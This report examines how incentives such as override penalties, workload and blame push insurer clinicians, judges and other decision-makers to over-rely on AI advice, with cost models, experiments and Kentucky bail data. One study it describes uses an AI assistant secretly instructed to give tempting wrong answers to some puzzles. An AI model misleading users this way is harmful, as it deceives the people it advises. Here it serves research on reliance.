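# How Incentives Push Decision-Makers to Rely on AI Advice, and Why the Reliance Lasts

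## What structural risk from incentives means

Structural risk is risk that arises from the incentives and relations among people and organisations, even when none of them makes a mistake or means harm. Writers on artificial intelligence took up the term in 2019. It bears closely on AI advice, meaning a prediction or recommendation from an AI system or algorithm that a person or organisation may accept or reject. Judges, doctors, insurers, officials and military commanders now make many decisions with such advice. How far they follow it depends partly on its quality, but also on what they save by following it and what they might risk by rejecting it. Those incentives can stay the same while the quality of the advice gets worse.

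For example, a patient's doctor asks a health insurer to approve a course of spinal injections. The treatment needs prior authorization, which means the insurer will pay only if it approves the treatment beforehand. Software processes the request and the medical record and recommends refusal. A clinician who works for the insurer sees the recommendation and has to decide whether to sign off on it. Four parties have something at stake. The vendor built the software and wants to keep the contract. The insurer is the buying organisation, and it pays for both treatments and the clinician's hours. The clinician is the person deciding, and has a queue of other files waiting. The patient is the person affected, and chose neither the software nor the clinician.

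This is common in the United States. *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026) cites a survey in which 84% of health insurers used AI or machine learning, most of them for prior authorization and similar reviews. In one pilot in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, a licensed clinician must review every refusal, but the vendor can earn a share of the savings, according to the *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare.

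If the refusal is wrong, the patient goes without the injections and the insurer keeps the money unless an appeal succeeds. The clinician may never hear of the case again. The clinician's private cost (the harm from a decision that falls on whoever makes it) is small compared with the harm to the patient. This can happen even when the software works as specified and the clinician is competent and well-meaning.

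### Accident, misuse and structure

In 2019 most analysts divided the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant people using a system for bad ends, such as making fake videos. Accidents meant systems behaving in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) called both categories useful but argued that they leave out a great deal, because each focuses on the last link in a chain of causes, the person who abused the tool or the machine that failed. Policy then focuses on that link too, by punishing the culprit or getting the engineer to be more careful.

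Their structural perspective assumes that, in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would barely change the level of risk. They compared this to an avalanche, where asking what made the slope so steep may be more useful than asking which event set the snow moving. Their historical example was the railways of 1914, which ran as their builders intended. On one prominent but still contested reading, interlocking timetables forced European states into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped to start and widen the First World War.

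Structure and technology affect each other. Existing pressures shape how people build and use AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave the example of the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Early commentary blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, and that engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. AI also changes the pressures. For example, if better data processing let one state track another's hidden missiles, the second state would have a reason to strike early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

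Both directions appear in the insurer's case. Pressure to hold down spending influences which software the insurer buys and how much time it allows for each file. Once the software does the first reading, the insurer can employ fewer clinicians, and it then no longer has enough staff to read every file in full.

The assumption about single agents needs care, though, because the structural claim concerns patterns over many decisions and applies only weakly to any single one. With a more stubborn clinician, this particular patient may well get the injections. But the insurer's overall refusal rate would hardly change if the next thousand files went to colleagues with the same queue and the same targets.

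The meaning of "structural risk" is also disputed. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, argued that it is primarily a perspective one can take on any risk, rather than a fixed set of risks. The Uber crash, for example, was partly an accident but also had structural causes. On this view it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, but one can ask how much incentives contributed to a given risk and how much changing them would help. Clarke later went further in a reply to a reader, calling the abstraction mostly unnecessary because things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, and often through a mixture.

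Others do treat structural risk as a class. *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023) classes the large majority of existential risk from AI as structural, "like climate change". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by a Google DeepMind group including Dafoe, Shah and Irpan (2025), lists structural risks beside misuse, misalignment and mistakes. It defines structural risks as harms from the interplay of several people, organisations or AI systems that nobody could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls. But it adds that the four areas overlap and are not a categorization. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) describes structural risks as both distinct from accidents and misuse and foundational to them.

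The perspective reading suits AI advice better, so from here on "structural" describes a kind of cause. If one insurer's pay rule drives its clinicians to sign bad refusals, DeepMind's strict definition would exclude the case because changing that one insurer's behaviour would prevent the harm, even though incentives explain nearly all of it. The perspective reading includes such cases. It also allows for mixed cases, which are probably common, where the software misread the record (an accident) and the clinician had good private reasons not to check it.

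This choice leaves one worry about the word "structural". In the discussion under Krueger's post, Rohin Shah, later the lead author of the DeepMind paper, observed that people readily blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but feared that the alternative leads people to think developers need only be more careful, when incentives will push them to be less careful. Both concerns apply to insurers. Somebody chose the pay rule and the staffing level, and explaining that choice by incentives does not excuse it.

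### Advice, reliance and the reasons for it

In this report, a *prediction* is a system's estimate of what will happen or what is the case, such as a 90% chance that a request fails the insurer's criteria. A *recommendation* is a stated course of action, such as "refuse", and it usually comes from a prediction plus a cut-off that somebody chose. People don't always keep the two separate. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) point out in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* that a doctor may read a high risk score as a recommendation to test the patient even when the screen shows only the number. An *override* is a decision that departs from the recommendation.

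*Over-reliance* means following AI advice more often, or with less checking, than its accuracy justifies. The term describes what people do, not how much they trust the advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, and note that people also rely on a system to save time, reduce their workload or avoid risk. (They also note that an older typology of automation calls over-reliance "misuse", which is unrelated to misuse in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense.) A high rate of agreement does not establish over-reliance, because a clinician who signs 95% of the recommended refusals may have reached the same view independently in most of them. Some experiments therefore record people's answers before they see the advice and count how often they switch.

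*Automation bias* is the psychological tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the experiments, found that it produces errors of commission, where people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss something because the machine did not flag it. The bias affected experts as well as novices, and training or instructions did not prevent it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) extends the idea to organisations that favour a system's output even when other information contradicts it.

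McLaughlin and Spiess explain why a person might distrust an AI recommendation and follow it anyway. In their account, a recommendation can change a decision by changing the decision-maker's beliefs, because she learns something or thinks she does. It can also change the decision by exposing her to personal consequences if she departs from it. A judge may hesitate to release a defendant against a recommendation to jail because she fears repercussions, even if she believes the defendant is low-risk. A mistaken belief in the AI distorts her estimate of how likely a bad outcome is, whereas self-interest changes how sure she has to be before she acts on her estimate, without changing the estimate itself.

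A rough way to tell whether the problem is a mistaken belief or an incentive is to convince the clinician that the software is wrong about this patient. If she then approves the injections, the problem was a mistaken belief. If she still signs the refusal because an override means filling in a form and talking to her manager, better information about the software would not have helped.

Ibrahim and colleagues report that definitions across disciplines commonly describe over-reliance as typically unintentional. That seems too narrow, because a clinician may know that she is signing faster than she should.

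European law shows how a focus on belief can leave out incentives. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission text) requires providers (vendors) to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets human overseers "remain aware" of automation bias and decide to "disregard, override or reverse" an output. Awareness may help someone who trusts the machine too much, but it doesn't help someone who has noticed the error and would be worse off for reporting it. Permission to override the output doesn't give that person a reason to do so. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) adds that the awareness duty falls on the provider, while the deployer (the buying organisation) controls workload and other organisational causes of automation bias.

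The point about workload also shows that belief and self-interest are harder to separate in practice than in theory. A long queue makes people less attentive, which increases automation bias, and it also gives them a good reason to save time. Both can influence the same clinician in one afternoon, and her signature doesn't show which one led her to accept the AI's advice.

### Seven things an organisation wants

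The clinician's reasons come largely from her employer, and employers want many things from a decision process. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) lists seven incentives that affect whether an organisation adopts a new decision aid. The right-hand column applies each to the insurer.

| Incentive | What it means for Pilditch | In the insurer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Reaching the desired outcome, with gains large enough to repay the trouble of changing | The insurer compares spending and appeals with its impression of the old process |
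| Cost | The price of the tool, training and labour | Fewer clinician hours per file |
| Smoothness | Little disruption to current operations | Software that fits the existing claims screen beats software that needs months of retraining |
| Speed | Decisions within a limited window | Requests have deadlines, and backlogs draw complaints |
| Accountability | Being able to show how and why a decision came about, and who made it | The recommendation puts a ready-made reason on file |
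| Reputation | The effect on future business, investors or political standing | Publicity about refused care hurts, and so does a name for waste |
| Time horizon | Near consequences count for more than distant ones | Savings arrive this year, while harm from an untreated condition may surface much later |

Accuracy has no row of its own because it matters only through efficacy, and only as far as the organisation's desired outcome depends on it. Even then, perceived efficacy is what counts. Pilditch expects cheap, easy tools to spread when people believe them at least as good as current practice, "whether correctly or not". He contrasts them with older software for structured reasoning, which was designed to improve judgement but required long training and changes to how groups decide, and had mixed success. Spreadsheets and email saved hours of work and were adopted almost everywhere.

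Pilditch allows that accuracy comes first in some trades, such as actuarial work and insurance, because errors there are measurable and decide whether the organisation survives. But one insurer can be scrupulous about accuracy in one department and fairly indifferent to it in another, depending on who bears the loss from errors. It prices risks with great care because it loses its own money when it misprices them, but it loses little when it wrongly refuses an injection unless somebody appeals.

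Pilditch drew up the list from his own analysis, without surveying organisations or ranking the seven items by strength. He was thinking more of strategy and policy, where feedback is scarce, than of routine claims review. Not all seven favour AI. A demand for accountability can count against a system whose reasoning nobody can explain, and smoothness favours whatever is already in place. The list is useful mainly as a reminder that many reasons to adopt or follow AI advice have no direct connection to whether the advice is right.

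### When an incentive counts as a risk

An incentive to follow AI advice creates a structural risk when it raises reliance regardless of whether the advice is good. The incentive is not bad in itself, since patients gain when a clinician follows software that is better than she is.

The test can be run as a thought experiment. Suppose the vendor replaces the software overnight with a version that makes twice as many mistakes, and the insurer has the means to find out. The question is whether anyone now has a reason to follow it less. If the vendor must refund its fee whenever an appeal succeeds, it has a reason to care, at least about errors that patients appeal. But if clinicians have a quota of files per hour, the quota pushes them towards a quick signature just as hard as before. Most real incentives fall somewhere between these two cases, so the result of the test is a matter of degree.

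An incentive that fails the test is a risk even if the advice happens to be good and so hurts no one for years. Engineers likewise count a worn cable as a hazard before it snaps. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies this usage to AI. It comes from systems safety, the study of how accidents arise in complex organisations, where a hazard is a condition that can lead to a loss, whether or not the loss has happened.

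Incentives can also push people away from good advice. Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, models a worker who shapes his forecasts to make his firm think he is skilled, which can lead him to ignore a more accurate algorithm. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) argues that concern for one's image could push people toward or away from AI advice, since they can look lazy if they always agree with the AI and backward if they always disagree. In both cases, the pressure is a problem because it doesn't depend on whether the advice is right.

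Adoption itself changes what each party later gains or loses. Pilditch names shifting incentives among the structural risks and includes them in a larger account of loops that reinforce one another, but the basic mechanism is simpler. The insurer still wants to save money, as it did before it bought the software, but the alternatives to relying on the software now have more drawbacks. Before adoption, a clinician who approved the injections was doing her job. Now the same approval is an override, which somebody may count. The wish to avoid disruption, once a reason not to install the software, is now a reason to keep it. And if the insurer has let half its reviewers go, it would have to hire them back to have every file read in full.

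Incentives can also shift against relying on the software. A run of successful appeals, or one notorious refusal, can make signing off on the software's recommendation riskier than overriding it. A shift in either direction limits what an organisation can learn from a trial. A pilot in the first month, while the old staff are still in place and nobody is counting overrides, measures how clinicians use the software under incentives that the software is about to change.

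## Why following AI advice can be the cheapest choice for the decision-maker

A clinician who suspects that the software is wrong about a patient may still lose less by signing the refusal it recommends than by objecting. Which choice leaves her better off depends on how often the AI errs, how often she errs when she reviews a file herself, how large the loss from an error is, and how much effort her own review takes. It also depends on how much of that loss falls on her, which can differ between errors she made by following the advice and errors she made by overriding it.

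### A cost model with invented numbers

Call the AI's error rate *a*, her own error rate *h*, the cost of an error *L* and her effort *e*. She bears a share *f* of an error's cost if she followed the advice and a share *o* if she overrode it. Her expected cost is then

- *f* × *a* × *L* if she follows the AI
- *o* × *h* × *L* + *e* if she decides for herself.

Society as a whole, including her, pays *a* × *L* when she follows and *h* × *L* + *e* when she decides for herself.

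Suppose, using invented numbers, that an error causes other people a loss of 100. The AI is wrong 10% of the time and the clinician 5%. When an error occurs, she bears 20% of the loss if she followed the advice and all of it if she overrode it, for example through damages or lost pay. To keep the sums simple, assume that whatever she loses offsets someone else's loss, so the total stays at 100.

Following the AI then causes society an average loss of 10, of which she bears 2. Overriding it causes an average loss of 5, all of which she bears, before counting any effort. Although she is more accurate than the AI, deferring to it reduces her own average loss by 3 and increases society's by 5.

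| Change to the example | Following costs her | Overriding costs her | Cheaper for her | Cheaper for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 | Follow | Override |
| AI wrong 20% of the time | 4 | 5 | Follow | Override |
| AI wrong 30% of the time | 6 | 5 | Override | Override |
| She bears 60% after following | 6 | 5 | Override | Override |
| She bears 30% after overriding | 2 | 1.5 | Override | Override |
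| She is wrong 1% of the time | 2 | 1 | Override | Override |
| An error costs 1,000 | 20 | 50 | Follow | Override |
| She bears 20% either way, effort costs 3 | 2 | 4 | Follow | Override |
| She bears everything either way, effort costs 3 | 10 | 8 | Override | Override |
| She bears everything either way, effort costs 6 | 10 | 11 | Follow | Follow |

With the original shares and no effort, the AI would have to be wrong more than 25% of the time, five times her own error rate, before she had a reason to stop following it. If the vendor swapped in software with twice as many errors, she would keep signing. Her incentive is therefore a structural risk by the test in the previous section.

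Raising the stakes does not help if the shares stay unequal. When an error costs 1,000, both of her costs rise tenfold, and she saves 30 by following instead of 3. Higher stakes do help when effort is the obstacle, because the effort of reading a file doesn't grow with the harm. If she bears 20% either way and effort costs 3, she follows when an error costs 100. When an error costs 1,000, she overrides, because overriding costs her 13 and following costs her 20. The last row shows that effort is a real cost. When her own work costs more than the errors it prevents, following is best for everyone and is not over-reliance.

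The error rates are averages over many files, so the example compares two habits, always signing and always deciding for herself. When she and the AI disagree on a yes-or-no file, one of them must be right. If their errors are independent, the AI is wrong in about 68% of these disagreements, and overriding it would be better for society. But she loses 20 if she wrongly follows the AI and 100 if she wrongly overrides it, so overriding is in her interest only if she is more than 83% sure that the AI is wrong.

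Incentives can also lead a decision-maker to rely on AI too little. If she were instead held fully responsible for errors made with the AI but only lightly responsible for her own, it would be in her interest to ignore some advice that was better than her own judgement.

### A price on departing from the recommendation

McLaughlin and Spiess built a formal model of decisions in which overriding an algorithm's advice has its own downside for the decision-maker. A designer decides when the algorithm will recommend a safe or a risky action, and the decision-maker then acts. For a judge in a bail hearing, jailing the defendant is the safe action and release is the risky one, since the defendant may commit a crime or fail to return to court. The judge and the algorithm each have information the other lacks, because the judge hears the defendant answer questions and the algorithm draws on a large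 database of past defendants.

The judge wants the same outcomes as the designer, except that she suffers an extra loss if she overrides the recommendation and turns out to be wrong. She suffers no extra loss if the override turns out well. She knows how recommendations relate to outcomes and interprets them correctly, so the model includes no automation bias, and any excess deference in it comes from the extra loss.

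McLaughlin and Spiess give institutional and psychological reasons for such a loss. A doctor who harms a patient may have to show that she followed accepted practice, and a manager can defend a bad hire more easily if the screening test was favourable. Institutions also often penalize one kind of error more than another. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may annoy an insurer but will rarely face a lawsuit, and an unnecessary detention is hard to detect because nobody observes how the jailed defendant would have behaved if released. The psychological reason is that people tend to feel losses more strongly than gains, and they may measure losses against the outcome of following the recommendation.

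Without the extra loss, the judge releases a defendant if the probability of a bad outcome is no higher than

cost of wrongly jailing ÷ (cost of wrongly jailing + cost of wrongly releasing).

After a recommendation to jail, she adds the extra loss to the denominator of that fraction. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each kind of error carries a loss of 1 and the extra loss is 4. Her limit falls from one half to one sixth, so she jails a defendant who she thinks has only a 20% chance of causing trouble. Her loss from a wrongful override is now five times her loss from a wrongful jailing on the algorithm's advice. This is the same ratio as the clinician's 100 to 20, so she also needs to be 83% certain before overriding. If effort is ignored, reducing the loss for errors made by following advice has the same effect on the choice as increasing the loss for errors made by overriding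 it.

The main result is that a larger extra loss makes the judge follow the recommendation more often and makes decisions worse, because she stops acting on what only she knows. The effect is strongest in hard cases, because a judge who could easily be wrong either way has good reason to follow the algorithm, while one who is certain of the right answer risks nothing by departing from it. In some settings, any recommendation leads to worse decisions than no recommendation. This can't happen in the model without the extra loss, since a decision-maker who interprets information correctly can't be worse off for having it.

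If judges are afraid to override "jail", the designer should make the algorithm recommend it somewhat less often than it otherwise would. The algorithm can also return a neutral "don't know" in borderline cases, so the judge learns that the risk is intermediate and is free to use her own information. Provided nobody penalises errors made after a neutral message, some scheme of this kind does at least as well as either the judge or the algorithm alone.

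If the judge already sees the full risk score, a "jail" label adds no information and only increases the penalty for disagreeing, so the designer should leave it out. Where a high score itself acts as a recommendation, hiding mid-range scores can improve decisions even though it withholds information. Hiding them would do harm if judges faced no penalty for departing from the recommendation.

All of this assumes that the designer wants good decisions and has some idea of how large the extra loss is. An insurer that gains from wrongful refusals has little reason to soften its software's recommendations. The model also does not estimate the extra loss in any real court or clinic. The study of Kentucky bail decisions, discussed under blame and legal liability, is more informative on that question.

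### What effort does without a penalty

The effort of checking advice, by itself, harms decisions less than a penalty for overriding it, at least when the decisions are simple. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) analysed a decision-maker who receives advice, chooses how much effort to put into gathering more information, and then acts. They measured the quality of her final decision without counting her effort. When there are only two possible states of the world, such as a patient having a disease or not, advice never lowers the average quality of decisions. This holds for any set of actions and for a broad range of assumptions about how much effort checking takes. She may check less, but what she learns from the advice makes up for it.

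With three possible states, the guarantee fails. In one example, a treatment greatly helps severely ill patients, slightly helps low-risk patients and harms a third group. Without advice, the doctor pays for diagnostic tests before deciding. Advice can make her confident enough to skip the tests, even though they would have improved her decision more than the advice did. Making the advice more informative can lower decision quality at first and raise it only later.

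So in a yes-or-no case, effort alone can't make advice worse than no advice, whereas McLaughlin and Spiess's penalty can. Even so, the clinician may check less than her patients would want, and she may not interpret the advice as correctly as the theory assumes.

People do seem to weigh effort roughly as these models assume. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Adding an explanation to the AI's answer reduced over-reliance only when the mazes were hard, because checking the explanation then took much less work than solving the maze. In one of the experiments, with 114 people, over-reliance fell as the payment for a correct answer rose. Vasconcelos and colleagues concluded that over-reliance is a strategic choice and not an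 inevitable feature of human thinking.

### When Thinking Pays Off

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, a paper first released in November 2025, put the effort argument into a single rule and then tested ways of paying people to resist it. In their model a person can accept the AI's answer for free or solve the problem herself at some effort. She earns the same reward for a correct answer and pays the same penalty for a wrong one whichever route she takes. She does best to accept whenever

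AI's accuracy ≥ her own accuracy − effort ÷ (reward + penalty).

If effort costs 1, the reward is 6 and the penalty is 4 (invented figures), a person should accept an AI's answer when its accuracy is within 10 percentage points of her own. Someone who is right 85% of the time should therefore accept the answer of an AI that is right only 76% of the time, even if she knows both accuracies. Raising the reward and penalty shrinks this gap but can't close it completely unless effort costs nothing. A bonus for correct independent answers can close it if the bonus equals the cost of her effort divided by her own accuracy.

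For the experiment, the researchers recruited 180 US residents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and assigned 60 to each of three pay schemes. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or classified the photograph themselves. The researchers picked ten photographs that people and the AI classified about equally well, ten that the AI classified better and ten that people classified better.

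All three schemes had the same maximum payout of £1.80. Standard pay was 6p per correct answer. The flat bonus scheme paid 3p per correct answer, plus another 3p if the participant had chosen to work it out independently. The targeted scheme also paid 3p per correct answer, but offered a 6p bonus only on images where the AI's confidence was low.

| Result | Standard pay | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
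|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| The same, on images where people do better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Accuracy overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people do better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI does better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Images completed, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

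Both bonuses cut acceptance, by 1.59 standard deviations for the flat bonus and 1.34 for the targeted one. Part of that drop did not reflect less reliance on the AI, because participants could read the AI's answer, choose to "solve" the image and then enter the same answer to collect the bonus. Some wrote afterwards that they had chosen to solve images they already agreed with the AI about. Some matching answers must have been honest agreement, but matching answers were far more common under the flat bonus than under standard pay. The fairest measure of over-reliance is acceptance on the images where people do better than the AI, which began at 22% and fell by 7 to 9 percentage points.

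The effects on accuracy are much less certain. Overall accuracy fell by 0.10 standard deviations under the flat bonus and rose by 0.09 under the targeted one. Holstein and colleagues report both as highly significant, using a test that gives more weight to participants with more precise results. Their *t* value for the difference of 0.09 is 5.0, but an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60 would give about 0.5, which is far from significant. The gain of about 7 points on images where people do better (0.25 standard deviations) is more promising and fits the theory, but it also needs a larger replication. Participants under the targeted bonus also reported a heavier mental load and finished fewer images. The experiment is good evidence that pay changes whether people accept an answer without trying, but only weak evidence that it improves their decisions.

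### Higher stakes and less time

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, mostly did not find that raising the penalty for errors reduced over-reliance on AI advice. They had expected a reduction, which would follow if people over-rely because more effort isn't worth making. They asked 302 Prolific workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's advice, which was wrong for half of the reviews, and then gave a final answer. Every participant worked under three payment schemes: a $0.50 bonus for each correct answer; the same bonus with a $0.80 loss for each wrong one; and the same bonus only for correct answers given within 30 seconds.

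When participants could lose money, they spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. Their tendency to stick with a correct answer when the AI was wrong fell by 6% among those who saw no explanation of the advice and by 8% among those who saw one written by ChatGPT. The group that saw ChatGPT's explanation also became less likely to accept correct advice.

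The threat of loss did improve the use of advice in one group, the participants who were shown which words had influenced the software's prediction. They followed correct advice more often than with the same highlighting and an ordinary bonus, and they resisted wrong advice just as well. However, the highlighting itself had made people less likely to follow correct advice, and the threat only offset that effect. The group was no better at following correct advice than people who had seen no explanation and faced no threat.

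The choice of task probably explains much of the disappointing result. People can tell fake hotel reviews from real ones only about 55% of the time, so they gained almost nothing from the extra care. In the cost model, higher stakes favour independent work only if it is more accurate than the advice.

Stakes had a larger effect where people could find the right answer by thinking. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people short reasoning puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. Participants could consult an AI assistant, which had hidden instructions to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others. In an experiment with 450 participants, one group earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. When they consulted the AI and it was wrong, they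 overrode it 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the group without pay or feedback. They also followed correct advice slightly more often (92% against 88%), so they were not simply more suspicious of the AI. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of money and feedback, and even the paid group followed more than half of the wrong answers.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports a case that the effort argument can't explain. Participants answered obscure questions about films with help from an AI that was nearly always wrong, and could decline to answer. In one experiment with 843 participants, some gained $0.10 for a correct answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Among those with access to the AI, these stakes reduced requests for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six questions and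 raised correct answers from 11% to 16%. But participants with both the AI and the stakes declined only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those who faced the same stakes without AI.

Declining to answer took no more effort than copying the AI's answer, yet these participants lost money, on average, by answering. The most likely reason is overconfidence, since in a companion experiment access to the AI roughly doubled people's confidence in their answers, even when money was at stake. So incentives explain part of the deference in these experiments, and automation bias explains another part that small payments don't remove.

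Time limits harmed decisions more consistently than money improved them. Haduong and Smith's participants had 30 seconds per review and used about 20 on average. With the limit, those who saw explanations became worse at taking up correct advice and at resisting wrong advice, and one wrote that in the timed cases "I ended up relying on the AI's decision". In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, with 485 people, a 30-second limit cut accuracy on puzzles with AI available from 52% to 39%. Yet those who consulted the AI followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%). Deadlines clearly make decisions worse, but it is still unclear how much of the damage comes from extra deference and how much from poorer thinking generally.

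### From paid online tasks to professional work

The participants in these studies were mostly online workers who earned pennies per answer in a single session, on tasks outside any profession. Radiologists and judges have training, reputations and careers, and they usually care what happens to the people their decisions affect. This gives them more personal reason to be right and should make them check AI advice more. Haduong and Smith also expect experts to cope better with stress.

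Other differences between the experiment and real work suggest that people would rely on AI more at work. Many professionals earn a fixed salary whether or not a given decision is right, so the reward and penalty in Holstein and colleagues' rule may be small for any one file, while a heavy caseload makes it hard to spare the effort of checking. Holstein and colleagues are especially worried about medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation for this reason. The experimenters also made the AI wrong unusually often, so that they would have enough errors to study. When advice is wrong in one case out of fifty, a person can check for weeks without catching an error, and can expect to gain much less from checking than in the laboratory.

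The direction of the results therefore seems more likely to generalize than their size. It is reasonable to expect professionals to check less when checking takes more work and more when accuracy is rewarded, but a gain measured with ten-cent stakes is a poor guide to how large the gain would be in a hospital.

In the experiments, a wrong answer cost participants the same amount of money whether they had followed the AI or gone against it. The studies therefore provide evidence about effort and the size of the stakes, but hardly any about the unequal shares of blame that drive the clinician's choice in the worked example. Evidence on those shares has to come from settings where courts, employers and the public decide whom to blame.

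## Blame and legal liability

When a decision turns out badly, a recommendation on file affects how well the decision-maker can defend it. Suppose a judge releases a defendant who then commits a robbery before his trial. If a risk tool recommended release, she can say that she followed official guidance. If it recommended jail, her critics can quote the recommendation against her. In the cost model, the first effect lowers *f* (her share of the loss after following advice) and the second raises *o* (her share after overriding it), so both encourage her to follow the advice.

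*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) gives anecdotes about decision-makers deflecting blame and about the pressure to follow a risk rating. During New York's bail reforms, judges said in court that they were releasing people only "because the law forced them to". In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail was out of line with the man's risk assessment. A school therapist, talking about software that rates someone as high-risk, asked, "you're just going to let them go?" These anecdotes make it plausible that concern about blame affects decisions, but they can't establish how often it changes one.

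### Bail in Kentucky

The most careful evidence from real decisions comes from Kentucky, where Albright analysed about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. The tool was a checklist, far simpler than modern AI. A court officer answered twelve yes-or-no questions about the defendant and added up the points, out of a maximum of 24. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and having no verified local address added 2. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. The officer then described the case to a judge over the phone and could mention the risk level, but not the points. Within minutes, the judge decided whether the defendant would have to post money to leave jail.

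On 8 June 2011, a state law added to the existing risk levels a recommendation that judges set "lenient bail", meaning no money, for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The law recommended nothing for high-risk defendants and did not change the points or the cut-offs. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Before the law, judges had been setting lenient bail in only 32% of cases, although about 90% of defendants scored low or moderate.

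Albright first uses a difference-in-differences to compare the change in lenient bail among low- and moderate-risk defendants when the law began with the change among high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation. By this measure, lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, an increase of about 50%. The law also directed police to stop arresting people for many minor offences, so Albright excluded those offences to avoid mistaking a change in who was in jail for a change in how judges behaved.

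The second comparison covers only defendants near the cut-off, where someone with a score of 13 is about as risky as someone with a score of 14, but only the first gets the recommendation. After the law, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. The gap was already 6.5 percentage points before the law, because judges heard "moderate" instead of "high" for defendants just below the cut-off and because those just above it more often had a felony conviction. Among defendants with a score of 14, 16% got lenient bail, so the remaining 6.2 percentage points are an increase of about 40%.

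Neither figure isolates the effect of the recommendation, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Some judges may have become more lenient because they now heard the level. To estimate how many, Albright used the other cut-off, between low and moderate, where the level changes but the recommendation doesn't. Lenient bail jumped by 7.9 points at that cut-off before the law and by 9.9 after it. If judges react to the level the same way whenever they hear it, they were already hearing it in about 80% of cases before the law.

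In the remaining 20% of cases, the level was new. Even if the level accounted for the whole 6.5-point gap at the upper cut-off before the law, its full effect was at most 8.1 points, because 80% of 8.1 is 6.5. New use of the level therefore explains at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points (20% of 8.1), and the recommendation explains between 4.6 and 6.2. Albright's estimate of a 30–40% increase for marginal cases comes from this range.

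The range is less certain than it looks because it treats the estimated gaps as exact, although the estimates from before the law are noisy and rest on less than three months of data. But a simpler check supports the same conclusion. Some defendants faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no risk factors, so any judge could see that they were low-risk without hearing the risk level. Their rate of lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

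A change in incentives explains these results better than a change in predictions. A judge who already knows that a defendant is a moderate risk learns nothing more about him from a rule that moderate-risk defendants should go free. If recommendations mattered only as information, the law should have had almost no effect after accounting for the use of risk levels. Albright's explanation is that the law made a visible mistake less damaging for the judge. Albright told McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, that after the law some of the blame for a lenient choice "may go to the legislature".

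The role of blame is still an inference, though, because nobody measured how much trouble Kentucky's judges expected after a bad release, or whether the law reduced it. Some judges may have felt a duty to respect a statute, or accepted the legislature's view that the state was jailing too many people. Others may have found it easier not to give a reason. Each of these motives would make a recommendation matter without changing anyone's estimate of the risk, but none is fear of blame. Albright's 2025 abstract linked the results to reduced liability. The newer abstract refers more cautiously to recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions", which seems about right.

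The judges also kept a good deal of independence, since they still required money in about half of the cases where the law recommended against it. Albright studied what they decided but did not test whether their decisions improved. The Kentucky results are evidence that a recommendation increases reliance, which may or may not be over-reliance.

### What mock jurors punish

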